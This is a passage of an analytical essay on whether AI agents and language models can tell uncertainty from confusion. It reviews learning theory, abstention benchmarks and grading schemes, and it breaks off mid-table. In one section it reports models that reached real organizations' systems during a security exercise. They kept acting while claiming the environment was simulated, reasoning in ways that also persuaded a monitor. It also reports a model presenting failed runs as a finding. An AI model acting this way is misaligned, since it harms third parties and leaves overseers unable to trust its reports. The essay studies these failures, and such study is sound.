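Karni and Vierø's earlier work derives a utility for the unknown from an agent's bets, but this measures the agent's attitude to surprises without showing that the attitude is sensible. Past surprises are a better source for this utility. The company's notes on 200 outages included 40 with an unlisted cause, which suggests a ξ of 20%, and the notes could also record how each surprise turned out. But their average value depends heavily on rare disasters. If 39 surprises were worth 10 each and one was worth −1,000, the average would be about −15, while an agent whose records missed the disaster would put it at 10. Records may therefore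 give a usable ξ long before they give a usable *v*\*.

The agent may not need an exact figure. If it is certain that no surprise could be worth more than 30, it should take the guaranteed 10 in the first example, whatever *v*\* is. The agent's owner can also set limits in advance, such as how much extra downtime is acceptable to avoid an unknown risk to the data.

### Learners that say "I don't know"

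When an agent is in doubt, its safest choice is often to ask for help, and computer scientists have a precise theory of when to ask. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes the KWIK framework, in which a learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, but any answer it does give must be accurate.

Their simplest general method keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far. For example, suppose a bar has ten regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight, and it begins with 90 hypotheses, one for each possible pair of troublemaker and peacemaker.

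1. For each new group, the learner works out what every remaining hypothesis predicts.
2. If they all agree, it gives that answer.
3. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and then finds out what happened.
4. It deletes every hypothesis that made the wrong prediction.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner says it at most 89 times. A learner that memorized what each group did might need 1,024 observations. When observations are noisy, the guarantee becomes approximate. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the learner says "I don't know" for the first 185 flips.

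The framework came from research on agents that explore. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly travels between two points by one of three routes and pays a toll on each stretch, set by a formula with unknown weights. After one trip by the middle route, which costs 13, an agent using an ordinary statistical fit might estimate that each of the other routes costs 14 and take the middle route forever. A KWIK learner works out which tolls it can deduce from those it has already paid. It cannot deduce one toll on the top route, so it tries that route and finds that it costs only 12. Ordinary uncertainty can therefore be a reason to explore, even without confusion.

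Avoiding mistakes can require a learner to abstain very often. Suppose it must learn which of 40 yes-or-no conditions a rule requires. A learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a closely related problem called *inductive ambiguity identification*. The goal is a system that recognizes when its training data do not settle a case, and asks a person only then. The paper illustrates this with an old parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and researchers found that it had learned to recognize the weather, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed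 on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. A better system would have noticed that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud and asked a person about that case.

A KWIK learner with two hypotheses, one about tank type and one about brightness, would do this. If it saw an American tank in sunshine, the hypotheses would disagree and it would request a label. But if brightness were its only hypothesis, there would be no disagreement, and it would confidently call the tank Soviet. Taylor and colleagues point out that both KWIK and standard active learning, where the learner chooses which examples a person should label, represent ambiguity as disagreement among particular hypotheses. Both methods therefore flag the kind of doubt the agent has in version (a).

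### When the learner's list is wrong

Suppose the server agent is a KWIK learner with two hypotheses, disk and network, and someone asks whether replacing both would restore service. Both hypotheses predict that it would, so the agent answers "yes". The answer is wrong because the actual cause is a clock change. A KWIK learner sees the true result only after saying "I don't know", so the agent does not find out about its mistake.

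Li and colleagues' method has one way to discover that the truth is missing from its hypotheses, which is when the evidence eliminates all of them. This can never happen when the questions have yes-or-no answers. The learner receives evidence only when its hypotheses disagree, so some predict "yes" and others "no", and at least one survives. It can happen when there are more possible answers. If the disk hypothesis predicts 2 hours of downtime, the network hypothesis predicts 6, and the repair takes 9, the agent must reject both and knows that its list was wrong.

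The limit on saying "I don't know" makes matters worse. Li and colleagues apply it even when the truth is outside the learner's hypotheses, although the answers need not be accurate in that case. A confused learner must therefore eventually stop saying "I don't know". Adapting the framework to such cases is the last open problem in their paper.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011) took up that problem in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing the learner's best hypothesis to be somewhat wrong. An efficient learner of this kind can still be used to build an agent that explores efficiently, but learning can be much slower, even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues call this limitation severe because, even when all the hypotheses are linear, the number of labels a person must supply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

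Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set contains the right answer about, say, 95% of the time, provided that past and future cases are statistically alike. The truth need not be among the learner's hypotheses, which makes the method attractive for an agent that may be confused. But a new kind of outage would break the condition that cases are alike, and so may people who react to the system, such as an enemy who disguises its tanks. Taylor and colleagues also want guarantees for settings where a single error could be too many, and a 95% guarantee still allows errors.

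### Actions the agent has not thought of

A confused agent may be unaware of possible actions as well as possible explanations. In version (c), the agent has never considered resetting the clock as a repair. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, model this situation with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. They add a special action, "explore", which may reveal an action the agent did not know it had. Their agent suspects that something is missing; without that suspicion, it would do the best it could with the actions it knew.

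Whether exploring succeeds in the long run depends on *D*(1, *t*), the chance that the *t*-th attempt finds a new action, given that one remains hidden and all earlier attempts failed. This chance can rise over time, as it does when someone looking for the power button on a new phone rules out one spot after another. It can also fall, since someone looking for a proof may reasonably think after each failure that the next attempt is less likely to work.

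Halpern, Rong and Saxena prove that an agent can learn to act almost as well as if it had known every action from the start, provided that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) = \infty$$

If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this, as long as the hidden action would be a real improvement. Three examples show how sharp the difference is:

| Chance that attempt *t* succeeds | Found within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Ever |
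|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |

In the last row, the chances of discovery are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which shrink so fast that half of all such agents never find the action, however long they look. If the known action gives a reward of 4 per step and the hidden one gives 10, no strategy has an expected average above 7, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and that its reward is 10. So knowing the exact value of a discovery, which is more than any agent is likely to know about *v*\*, does not help if discovery is too unlikely.

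When the sum is infinite, how fast it grows determines how long learning takes. Halpern, Rong and Saxena's algorithm, URMAX, explores in each state until the chances of success add up to a set total. For a problem with 12 states and an allowed failure rate of 5%, it would explore 138 times in each state if every attempt had a 5% chance of success, but about 1,500 times if the chance on the *t*-th attempt were 1/(*t* + 1). If the sum grows extremely slowly, learning takes exponential time.

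The theorem gives a confused agent a clear reason to act differently, since exploring would be pointless for an agent that knew all its actions. But its assumptions are strong. Somebody has to supply *D*, the probability of discovering something that nobody has described. Exploring is assumed never to change the state, so the agent can't break anything by trying. Success is defined as a good long-run average, so the agent can fail thousands of times and still succeed, whereas an agent with one outage to fix can't. Halpern, Rong and Saxena advise robot designers to have engineers build in the actions when discovery would take too long.

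### Learners that add variables

An expert can often tell an agent in one sentence what it would take years to discover by exploring. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a barley farmer who chooses grain and fertilizer by experience, until one harvest comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer's model contained neither the fungus nor the fungicide, and planting more barley would probably never have revealed either.

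Knowing when to ask is the harder problem. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes a learner that asks when it finds a contradiction. An expert watches it work and sometimes tells it that another action would have been better. If the expert prefers action A to action B on one occasion, and B to A on another that looks identical to the learner, the learner concludes that the two occasions differed in some way it cannot see, because it assumes that the expert is always right. It asks what the difference was, and the expert names a variable. The learner also asks for a new variable if two states that look the same give different rewards.

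The server agent could use this method. Suppose the engineer recommended a new disk after one outage and a clock reset after another, but the agent's records of the two outages were identical. The agent would then have a reason to ask what it was missing. It would not need a statistical test to detect this sign of confusion, because one such contradiction is enough.

Once the learner hears of a new variable, it has to fit it into its beliefs. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee gives 70% to the hypothesis that whether it gets wet depends only on the rain, and 30% to the hypothesis that it depends on the rain and on where the robot is. It then learns that umbrellas exist. With the settings used in the experiments, it moves a tenth of each hypothesis's probability to a version that includes the umbrella:

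| Getting wet depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70% | 63% |
| Rain and location | 30% | 27% |
| Rain and umbrella | none | 7% |
| Rain, location and umbrella | none | 3% |

The learner keeps the old odds of 7 to 3, as in reverse Bayesianism, which Innes and Lascarides mention as related to their approach. It discards its old data because they don't include the new variable, but it keeps the conclusions it drew from them.

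A companion paper, Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, applies similar methods to one-off decisions. Between them, the two papers report these tests:

| Task | Full problem | What the learner knew at first | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching coffee | 6 variables, 4 actions | 1 variable, 1 action | 1,000 steps, 50 runs |
| Factory work | 14 variables, 14 actions | 1 variable, 4 actions | 10,000 steps, 20 runs |
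| One-off decisions | 36 variables, including actions | 1 outcome variable, 1 action variable | 5,000 trials, 100 runs |

In all three tasks, including the factory task with its 774,144 combinations of state and action, the standard learner ended up behaving optimally or nearly so. It also reached that point faster than a version that reset to its starting beliefs after each discovery, which supports keeping old conclusions when an agent's awareness grows.

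Some confusion can be permanent and nearly harmless. An expert who tolerated larger mistakes spoke up less, so the learner discovered fewer variables and actions. In the coffee task, the robot with the most tolerant expert never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, but it lost very little reward because getting wet was a minor nuisance. Innes and Lascarides guarantee only that the learner's long-run error will end up within what the expert tolerates.

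These results depend on an expert who knows the whole problem and never errs. If the expert were fallible, a contradiction might only mean that the expert had made a mistake, just as a strange test result might mean a broken tool. Still, the learner does more than the robot arm that learned little from pushes it could not explain, because the learner asks for the concept it lacks.

The method also assumes that the learner's initial variables are incomplete but not wrong. It can add variables but never remove them. It therefore suits version (c), where the agent needs to hear about clocks, but not version (d), where it needs to stop believing in "the server".

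### When unforeseen effects outweigh the rest

All these agents have a limited task, and feedback tells them how they are doing. An argument from 2025 concerns people who have neither advantage. Impartial altruists want to do as much good as possible for everyone, however distant in space or time. The argument runs as follows:

1. An impartial altruist has to count all the important effects of an act, including those on the far future.
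2. Nobody has thought of many of these effects, and people have only a vague idea of many others.
3. On some reasonable ways of putting a value on them, act A is better than act B. On other reasonable ways, it is worse.
4. Any choice among these ways is arbitrary.

It follows that an impartial altruist has no ground for ranking A above B, even if B is doing nothing.

The argument's main test case is work to prevent AI systems taking control from humans, because this work looks so clearly good. Its total value depends on whether humans or AI systems would treat other beings better if they spread through space. It also depends on whether safety research speeds up dangerous technology, makes companies complacent, or affects the chance of war. A person could assign numbers to all of these, but small changes in the numbers might reverse the conclusion.

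The argument doesn't apply to everyday goals such as curing a headache. To see why, suppose the known effects of act A are worth 10 and those of act B are worth 4. The unforeseen effects of each act could be worth anything from −100 to 100, and may differ between the two.

| Chance of unforeseen effects under either act | A's lead from known effects | What unforeseen effects could add or subtract |
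|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (curing a headache) | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| 90% (helping the far future) | 0.6 | 180 |

In the first row, A is better whatever the unforeseen effects are. In the second, they could easily make B better. The maxmin rule would still narrowly favour A, but it would favour B if B's worst unforeseen outcome were −99 instead of −100, and nobody could defend so fine a distinction.

The most natural reply is that unforeseen effects cancel out. If people have no reason to think these effects favour either act, they should treat them as equal on average, and A is better by 0.6. Using Halpern, Piermont and Vierø's single *v*\* gives the same result. Assuming that the effects cancel is reasonable when the agent has no relevant information, as when choosing which shoe to put on first. It is less convincing for AI policy, where people have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh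 them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this condition *complex cluelessness*.

Another reply appeals to theorems showing that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if maximizing some expected utility. If altruists can't avoid acting on some set of numbers, they may as well use their best guesses. But the theorems prove only that some utility function fits the person's choices, not that a guess about unimagined futures measures how good those futures would be.

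A stronger reply is that such guesses may be better than chance, and that even a slight advantage is a reason to follow them. Defenders of the argument answer that nobody can tell whether they are. Researchers could partly test this by checking whether people who predicted "some unforeseen harm" or "some unforeseen benefit" from past policies were right more often than not. A good record over twenty years would count against the third and fourth premises, though less and less for more distant effects. The argument is strongest for effects over the next million years, because nobody can collect such a record for them.

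Its main proponent also warns against equating unawareness with Knightian uncertainty or with non-realizability, where the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. The first warning is right, as the blue ball in Ellsberg's urn showed. The proponent's reason for the second is that many of the hypotheses people are unaware of are not self-referential. This reason supports the warning only if non-realizability means the special difficulty of an agent that has to model itself. If an agent has never thought of clock changes, the truth also lies outside its hypothesis space, even though no self-reference is involved.

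A better reason is that unawareness includes vagueness. An altruist's hypothesis space may contain a true hypothesis, such as "Humans settle other planets", that is too vague for anyone to say how good the outcome would be.

The dispute mixes questions about confusion with a question about ethics. The questions about confusion are whether people have missed important effects and whether their guesses about those effects are any good. The ethical question is whether effects on strangers in a million years should count as much as effects on people alive now, and someone's answer determines which row of the table they are in. A person who takes a pill for a headache also sets off an endless chain of unforeseen effects, and can ignore them only because the goal is to stop the headache. Two people who agree about what humanity has failed to imagine could therefore still disagree about whether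 anyone can rank the options.

Whoever gives an AI agent its goal settles much of the ethical question for it. A company that asks an agent to restore its server has limited which effects count, and the agent can probably put rough bounds on the harm an unforeseen cause could do. An agent told to do what is best for everyone, forever, would face the altruist's problem in full. Asking an engineer would not solve it, because she has not thought of most of the possibilities either.

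## Whether language models notice and report confusion

Most AI agents now run on large language models, which can list more possible causes of an outage than an engineer would think of. A model can still miss the actual cause, accept a question that makes no sense, or notice that something is wrong and answer anyway. Users see only the answer, so they need the model to report whether it is uncertain or confused.

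### Uncertainty in a conversation

The usual split of uncertainty into aleatoric (due to chance) and epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) gives a model little help in reporting confusion. Kirchhof and colleagues count seven schools of thought about what the two terms mean. Besides the definitions based on disagreement and on the number of surviving hypotheses, one school measures epistemic uncertainty by how far a case lies from the training data. Another defines it as total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part, so any dispute about the aleatoric part also affects the epistemic part.

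Conversation makes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty harder to apply. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and doesn't name a country. The release date differs between countries, so the question doesn't have a single answer and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty also looks epistemic, until the user fails to reply and it looks aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues cite two writers on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

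Kirchhof and colleagues propose three lines of research instead:

- **Underspecification.** The agent should recognize when the user has left out the task or a needed detail. More training can't remove this problem, because the missing information is in the user's head. In one dataset of Google queries, 56% of the test questions were ambiguous in this way.
- **Interactive learning.** The agent should ask follow-up questions, but not so many that the user gives up. It should also avoid the opposite faults of guessing the missing details silently or giving a vague answer that covers every case.
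- **Output uncertainties.** The agent should explain in words which possibilities remain, why it can't choose between them and what would help.

The last proposal matters most for telling confusion from uncertainty. An agent could report "60% disk" both in version (a) of the outage, where the disk or the network is at fault, and in version (c), where the clock changed. In words, it could say "It's the disk or the network, and a disk check would help" in version (a) and "Neither of my explanations fits well" in version (c).

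However, Kirchhof and colleagues mainly want the words to reflect what the agent believes. The agent in (c) believes that the cause is the disk or the network, so even a perfectly faithful report would leave out the clock. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that a plain number is better when another program has to read the output. Given only that number, the program could not tell (a) from (c).

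### What counts as abstaining

Researchers have mostly studied a simpler kind of report, abstention, where a model declines to answer or says that it doesn't know. Many later papers build on *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It also includes answerable questions so that a model can't do well by always abstaining. Some of the unanswerable mathematics and science questions come from solvable problems, with everything before the final question deleted.

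They group the questions into six scenarios, which differ in how close they come to confusion:

| Scenario | What is wrong | Nearest kind of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Doubt about the answer |
| Stale | The answer changed after the model's training | The true answer may be missing from those the model considers |
| Underspecified context | A needed fact is missing, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose | A gap in the question |
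| Underspecified intent | The user's aim is unclear | A gap in the question |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | The question assumes a single right answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | A fault in the question |

The scoring doesn't distinguish between "I don't know", a caveat and a correction of the user's mistake. A second language model reads each response and decides only whether it is an abstention, and all three can count as one. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) use the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A model passes whether it points out that leopards have no wings or says only that it can't help. A model can therefore score well by avoiding bad questions, even if it doesn't know what is wrong with them.

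The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints, include whether abstention was the right response, which could bias its decision about whether the model abstained.

*AbstentionOPSD*, from November 2026, reports that a single example can change when a reasoning model abstains. If so, a higher abstention rate may mean only that a model declines more readily. One example can hardly teach a model to recognize every kind of faulty question, though it might prompt the model to use an ability it already had.

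### Noticing a fault and answering anyway

A model that answers a faulty question may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it and said nothing. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests 12 language models on 1,145 tasks with an infeasible premise. It separately counts the tasks where a model goes ahead without questioning the premise and those where it recognizes the problem but complies anyway.

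The second measure depends on the denominator. Suppose a weak model notices 10 traps in 100 tasks and complies with all 10, while a strong model notices 90 and complies with 18. The weak model looks better over all the tasks, with 10% compliance against 18%, but it complied with every trap it noticed, while the strong model complied with only 20% of those it noticed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* therefore also reports compliance as a share of the cases where the model showed awareness of the trap.

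Models also often answer questions that lack necessary information. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models got most solvable questions right but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. Sometimes a model recognized that information was missing but kept reasoning and gave a definite answer anyway. Ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between recognizing missing information and abstaining, but did not close it.

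Kirichenko and colleagues had seen the same pattern in older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Abstention performance ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset. To isolate the effect of training for step-by-step reasoning, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they were built. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers.

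Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. They found that models often invented the missing facts, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to do that. Consistent with this, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* reports that rewarding efficient reasoning improves abstention on underspecified tasks.

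*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes all these failures as answers to a question the user didn't ask. A model that gives a dose for a dog of unknown weight has answered a question about a dog whose weight it made up. In version (d) of the outage, where a dozen machines have replaced "the server", an agent that blames the disk has answered a question about a machine that no longer exists. A second model could check for such failures by reading only the answer, reconstructing the question it fits and comparing that with the original. This would catch an invented weight but probably not the mistake in (d), because the answer fits the user's words and the user and the agent both assume that the server still exists.

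### Orders not to refuse

Models sometimes fail to report a fault because of their instructions. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested 11 models from eight developers on 291 tasks, most of which involved faults in the material rather than doubts about an answer. In 133 tasks, the model had to recognize which multiple-choice questions had no answer. In 33, it had to notice an ambiguity and ask about it, and in 125 it had to find errors in a draft solution.

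Kumar then added an order that ruled out the right behaviour. For the multiple-choice questions, it told the model to pick a letter and not to refuse. For the ambiguous tasks, it told the model not to ask for clarification. In some runs Kumar also added a threat, for example that someone would shut the model down or replace it. The table gives results for five of the models, with the drops in percentage points:

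| Model | Accuracy with neither | Drop with threat and order | Drop with order but no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3% | 30.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.3% | −0.2 | 2.9 |

Eight of the 11 models did significantly worse under the order, with or without the threat. The threat alone made almost no difference. Kumar concludes that the order causes the drop, but the order and the threat also seem to interact. In the table, adding the threat to the order tripled DeepSeek's drop and reduced Gemini's.

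Under the threat and the order, DeepSeek's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones didn't fall. Kumar calls this "cognitive collapse", which is probably the wrong description, because a model that could no longer think clearly should have done worse on both. The simpler explanation is that DeepSeek obeyed the order to choose a letter, and the scoring counted any letter on an unanswerable question as a mistake. A test that let the model comment after choosing a letter could settle whether it still noticed that the question had no answer.

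The order had little effect on the two Claude models except on the ambiguous tasks, where Sonnet's accuracy fell by 20.2 points and Haiku's by 14.1. These drops are hard to see in the overall figures because ambiguous tasks are only about a ninth of the total. Kumar points out that companies give similar orders in practice, such as telling a customer-service bot never to refuse a customer. A company that wants its agent to report confusion has to give it a permitted way to do so.

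### What grading rewards

Grading may also teach models not to report confusion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and taking points away for errors. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's probability of being right is *p*, answering pays on average only when

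$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t$$

With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) A model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. A model that is 70% confident has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

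This works well for version (a). The server agent is 60% confident in the disk, so it expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should say it doesn't know. In version (c), the agent is 86% confident in the disk after both tests have passed. It expects to gain 0.44 points, answers "disk" and loses 3. The penalty fails here because the agent weighs it using its own confidence, which is misplaced. Raising *t* to 0.9 would make the penalty 9 and lead this agent to abstain, but one more misleading log entry could push its confidence to 99%, and it would answer again.

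Abstaining for the right reason earns nothing extra either:

| Response in the outage | Disk fault | Network fault | Clock change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The disk" | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| "I don't know which of the two it is" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The cause isn't one I've thought of" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most useful report an agent could give after a clock change, but if the grader treats it as an abstention, it scores the same as the row above. Training under this scheme could still help indirectly if the training cases resemble later ones. A model that often met causes missing from its list, and lost 3 points each time, would plausibly learn to be less confident in such cases, much as a record of past surprises supports a catch-all. But it would learn only to lower its confidence, not to report why. To teach that, a grader would have to score "not on my list" separately from an abstention,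 with credit when it is true and a penalty when it is false.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with a similar incentive. A correct answer earns 1, a safe fallback such as "I don't know" earns *c* and an error earns 0. Subtracting *c* from all three and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 1, 0 and −*c*/(1 − *c*), which are the scores in Kalai and colleagues' scheme when *t* = *c*.

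The right incentive wasn't enough by itself. In a maze where an agent could try for a distant goal or walk to a safe square nearby, standard training with *c* at 0.4 soon produced an agent that always chose the safe square. Once an agent nearly always falls back, it hardly ever tries anything else, and the training signal that could correct it fades. Arora and colleagues therefore maximize a different quantity:

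$$(1-c)\,\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where *p<sub>S</sub>* is the probability of success and *p<sub>E</sub>* the probability of error. If success becomes very rare, the first term falls steeply, which pushes the agent to try again.

On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (*c* = 0.8) reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary model never abstained, it solved about 21% of the problems, while the cautious model solved about 18% and abstained on about 73%. About two thirds of the cautious model's answers were then correct, compared with about a fifth of the ordinary model's.

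This is a large improvement in handling doubt about an answer, and it required no labels marking which problems were too hard. Every AIME problem has an answer, so the result isn't evidence about how models handle faulty questions. One of the trained models abstained and wrote that it might need "specific theorems that I'm not currently recalling", which sounds like a report of a missing concept. But the reward didn't depend on the reason the model gave, so the training did nothing to make that reason accurate.

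### Models that believed they were in a simulation

These tests are short, and each contains a deliberately planted fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that encountered unintended false premises during long tasks. In four incidents, the instructions for a security exercise said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real organizations' systems.

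Claude Mythos 5, the model Anthropic worries about most, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic also reran parts of the task with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged possible real harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

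The model could state the hypothesis "this is real," and fresh copies of the model weighed it fairly, so the fault wasn't confusion in the strict sense. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

An internal research model came closer to an honest mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. No observation could count against this, because a perfect replica predicts the same observations as the real internet. Careful updating would still have helped. Suppose the instructions justify starting probabilities of 98.9% for an ordinary closed exercise, 0.1% for a replica of the whole internet and 1% for the real internet. Once the evidence rules out an ordinary exercise, the real internet is ten times as probable as the replica, at about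 91%. An agent that treats both kinds of simulation as one hypothesis can miss this, because "simulation" began at 99% and no test seems to rule it out.

The internal model eventually realized its mistake and stopped at once. But when Anthropic reran the task from earlier points, the model continued on most attempts, so stopping may have been luck. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It rarely questioned that assumption, although it became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

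The incidents also show that a model's own account may reveal little. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation because they repeatedly wrote that they were. It now regrets relying on what they wrote. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A monitoring system that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

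In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true in the reconstruction, so the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

### Signals inside a model

If a model's words are unreliable, its internal activity might be a better guide. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, but that the models don't abstain when it isn't. Anthropic also found weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements expressed more confidence than its internal activity indicated.

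A signal for "solvable" isn't enough to identify confusion, because a model might classify a problem as unsolvable when it is hard, when a fact is missing or when the question is nonsense. Separating hard problems from nonsensical ones would take two signals, one for a possibility to which the model assigns low probability and another for a case unlike anything it has learned.

Kirchhof and colleagues describe experiments in which Mucsányi and colleagues measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in image classifiers with many standard methods. The two measures rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They worked about equally well for spotting unfamiliar images and for predicting where human labellers would disagree. A user therefore can't tell from a high reading whether an image is unfamiliar to the classifier or one that people would label differently.

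A method by Mukhoti and colleagues separates the two by first checking whether an input is too far from the training data and then measuring how undecided the classifier is. Either result can make the classifier abstain. A language model could report the two results separately, but an unfamiliar cause doesn't always produce an unfamiliar input. The logs from the night of the clock change consist of ordinary timestamps and rejected logins, both common in the training data. The method would have to measure how far their combination is from the training data, which is harder.

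### Whether models can form new concepts

Recent mathematics strongly suggests that language models can invent new concepts, though some people suspect they can only rearrange those their makers gave them. If that suspicion were right, a model could at best report that a concept was missing and wait for someone to supply it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a quick check can expose a bad one. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the long and short codes that researchers knew. She had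 expected a proof to use a different, more natural code.

Other results in the same release support the point. Aaronson says the new matrix multiplication method takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six recent models open-ended research tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

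*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that someone could carry out. One failure closely resembled version (c). In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra could surely have explained the effect of a low token budget if someone had asked. It had the concept but didn't apply it, so it was unaware of the true cause only in Steele and Stefánsson's broader sense.

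The two bodies of evidence are compatible because an agent may be able to invent a concept it needs, yet never discover that it needs one. The Unique Games Conjecture is a precise statement, and a computer can check whether a proof establishes it, so a model can tell when its existing tools have failed and try to build new ones. But nothing in Epoch's pilot experiment flagged the token budget as a mistake.

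### A test of the reports

None of these studies shows that a model can tell uncertainty from confusion, because none compares the same report in both states while holding confidence fixed. Clock changes are unsuitable for such a test because every large model's training data covers them. Researchers would have to invent a machine with its own parts and faults, write two versions of its manual, and train a copy of the model on each. One version would cover three faults, and the other would omit the third fault and any hint of it.

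Both copies would then diagnose the same cases. For each, a copy would state its most likely cause, its confidence and, in its own words, what was stopping it from being sure. It would also choose one form of help, at a small cost:

1. another run of a test for a fault it knows about;
2. a list of further possible faults;
3. a fresh description of the machine.

The choice matters because a model can learn to say "I may be missing something" in every answer without penalty. A model that always paid for the second option would gain nothing from it whenever the fault was in its manual.

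The researchers would compare only cases where the copies were equally confident, say about 60%. Possible results might look like this:

| How often the copy asks for further faults | Third fault in its manual | Third fault missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests follow confidence alone | 30% | 30% |
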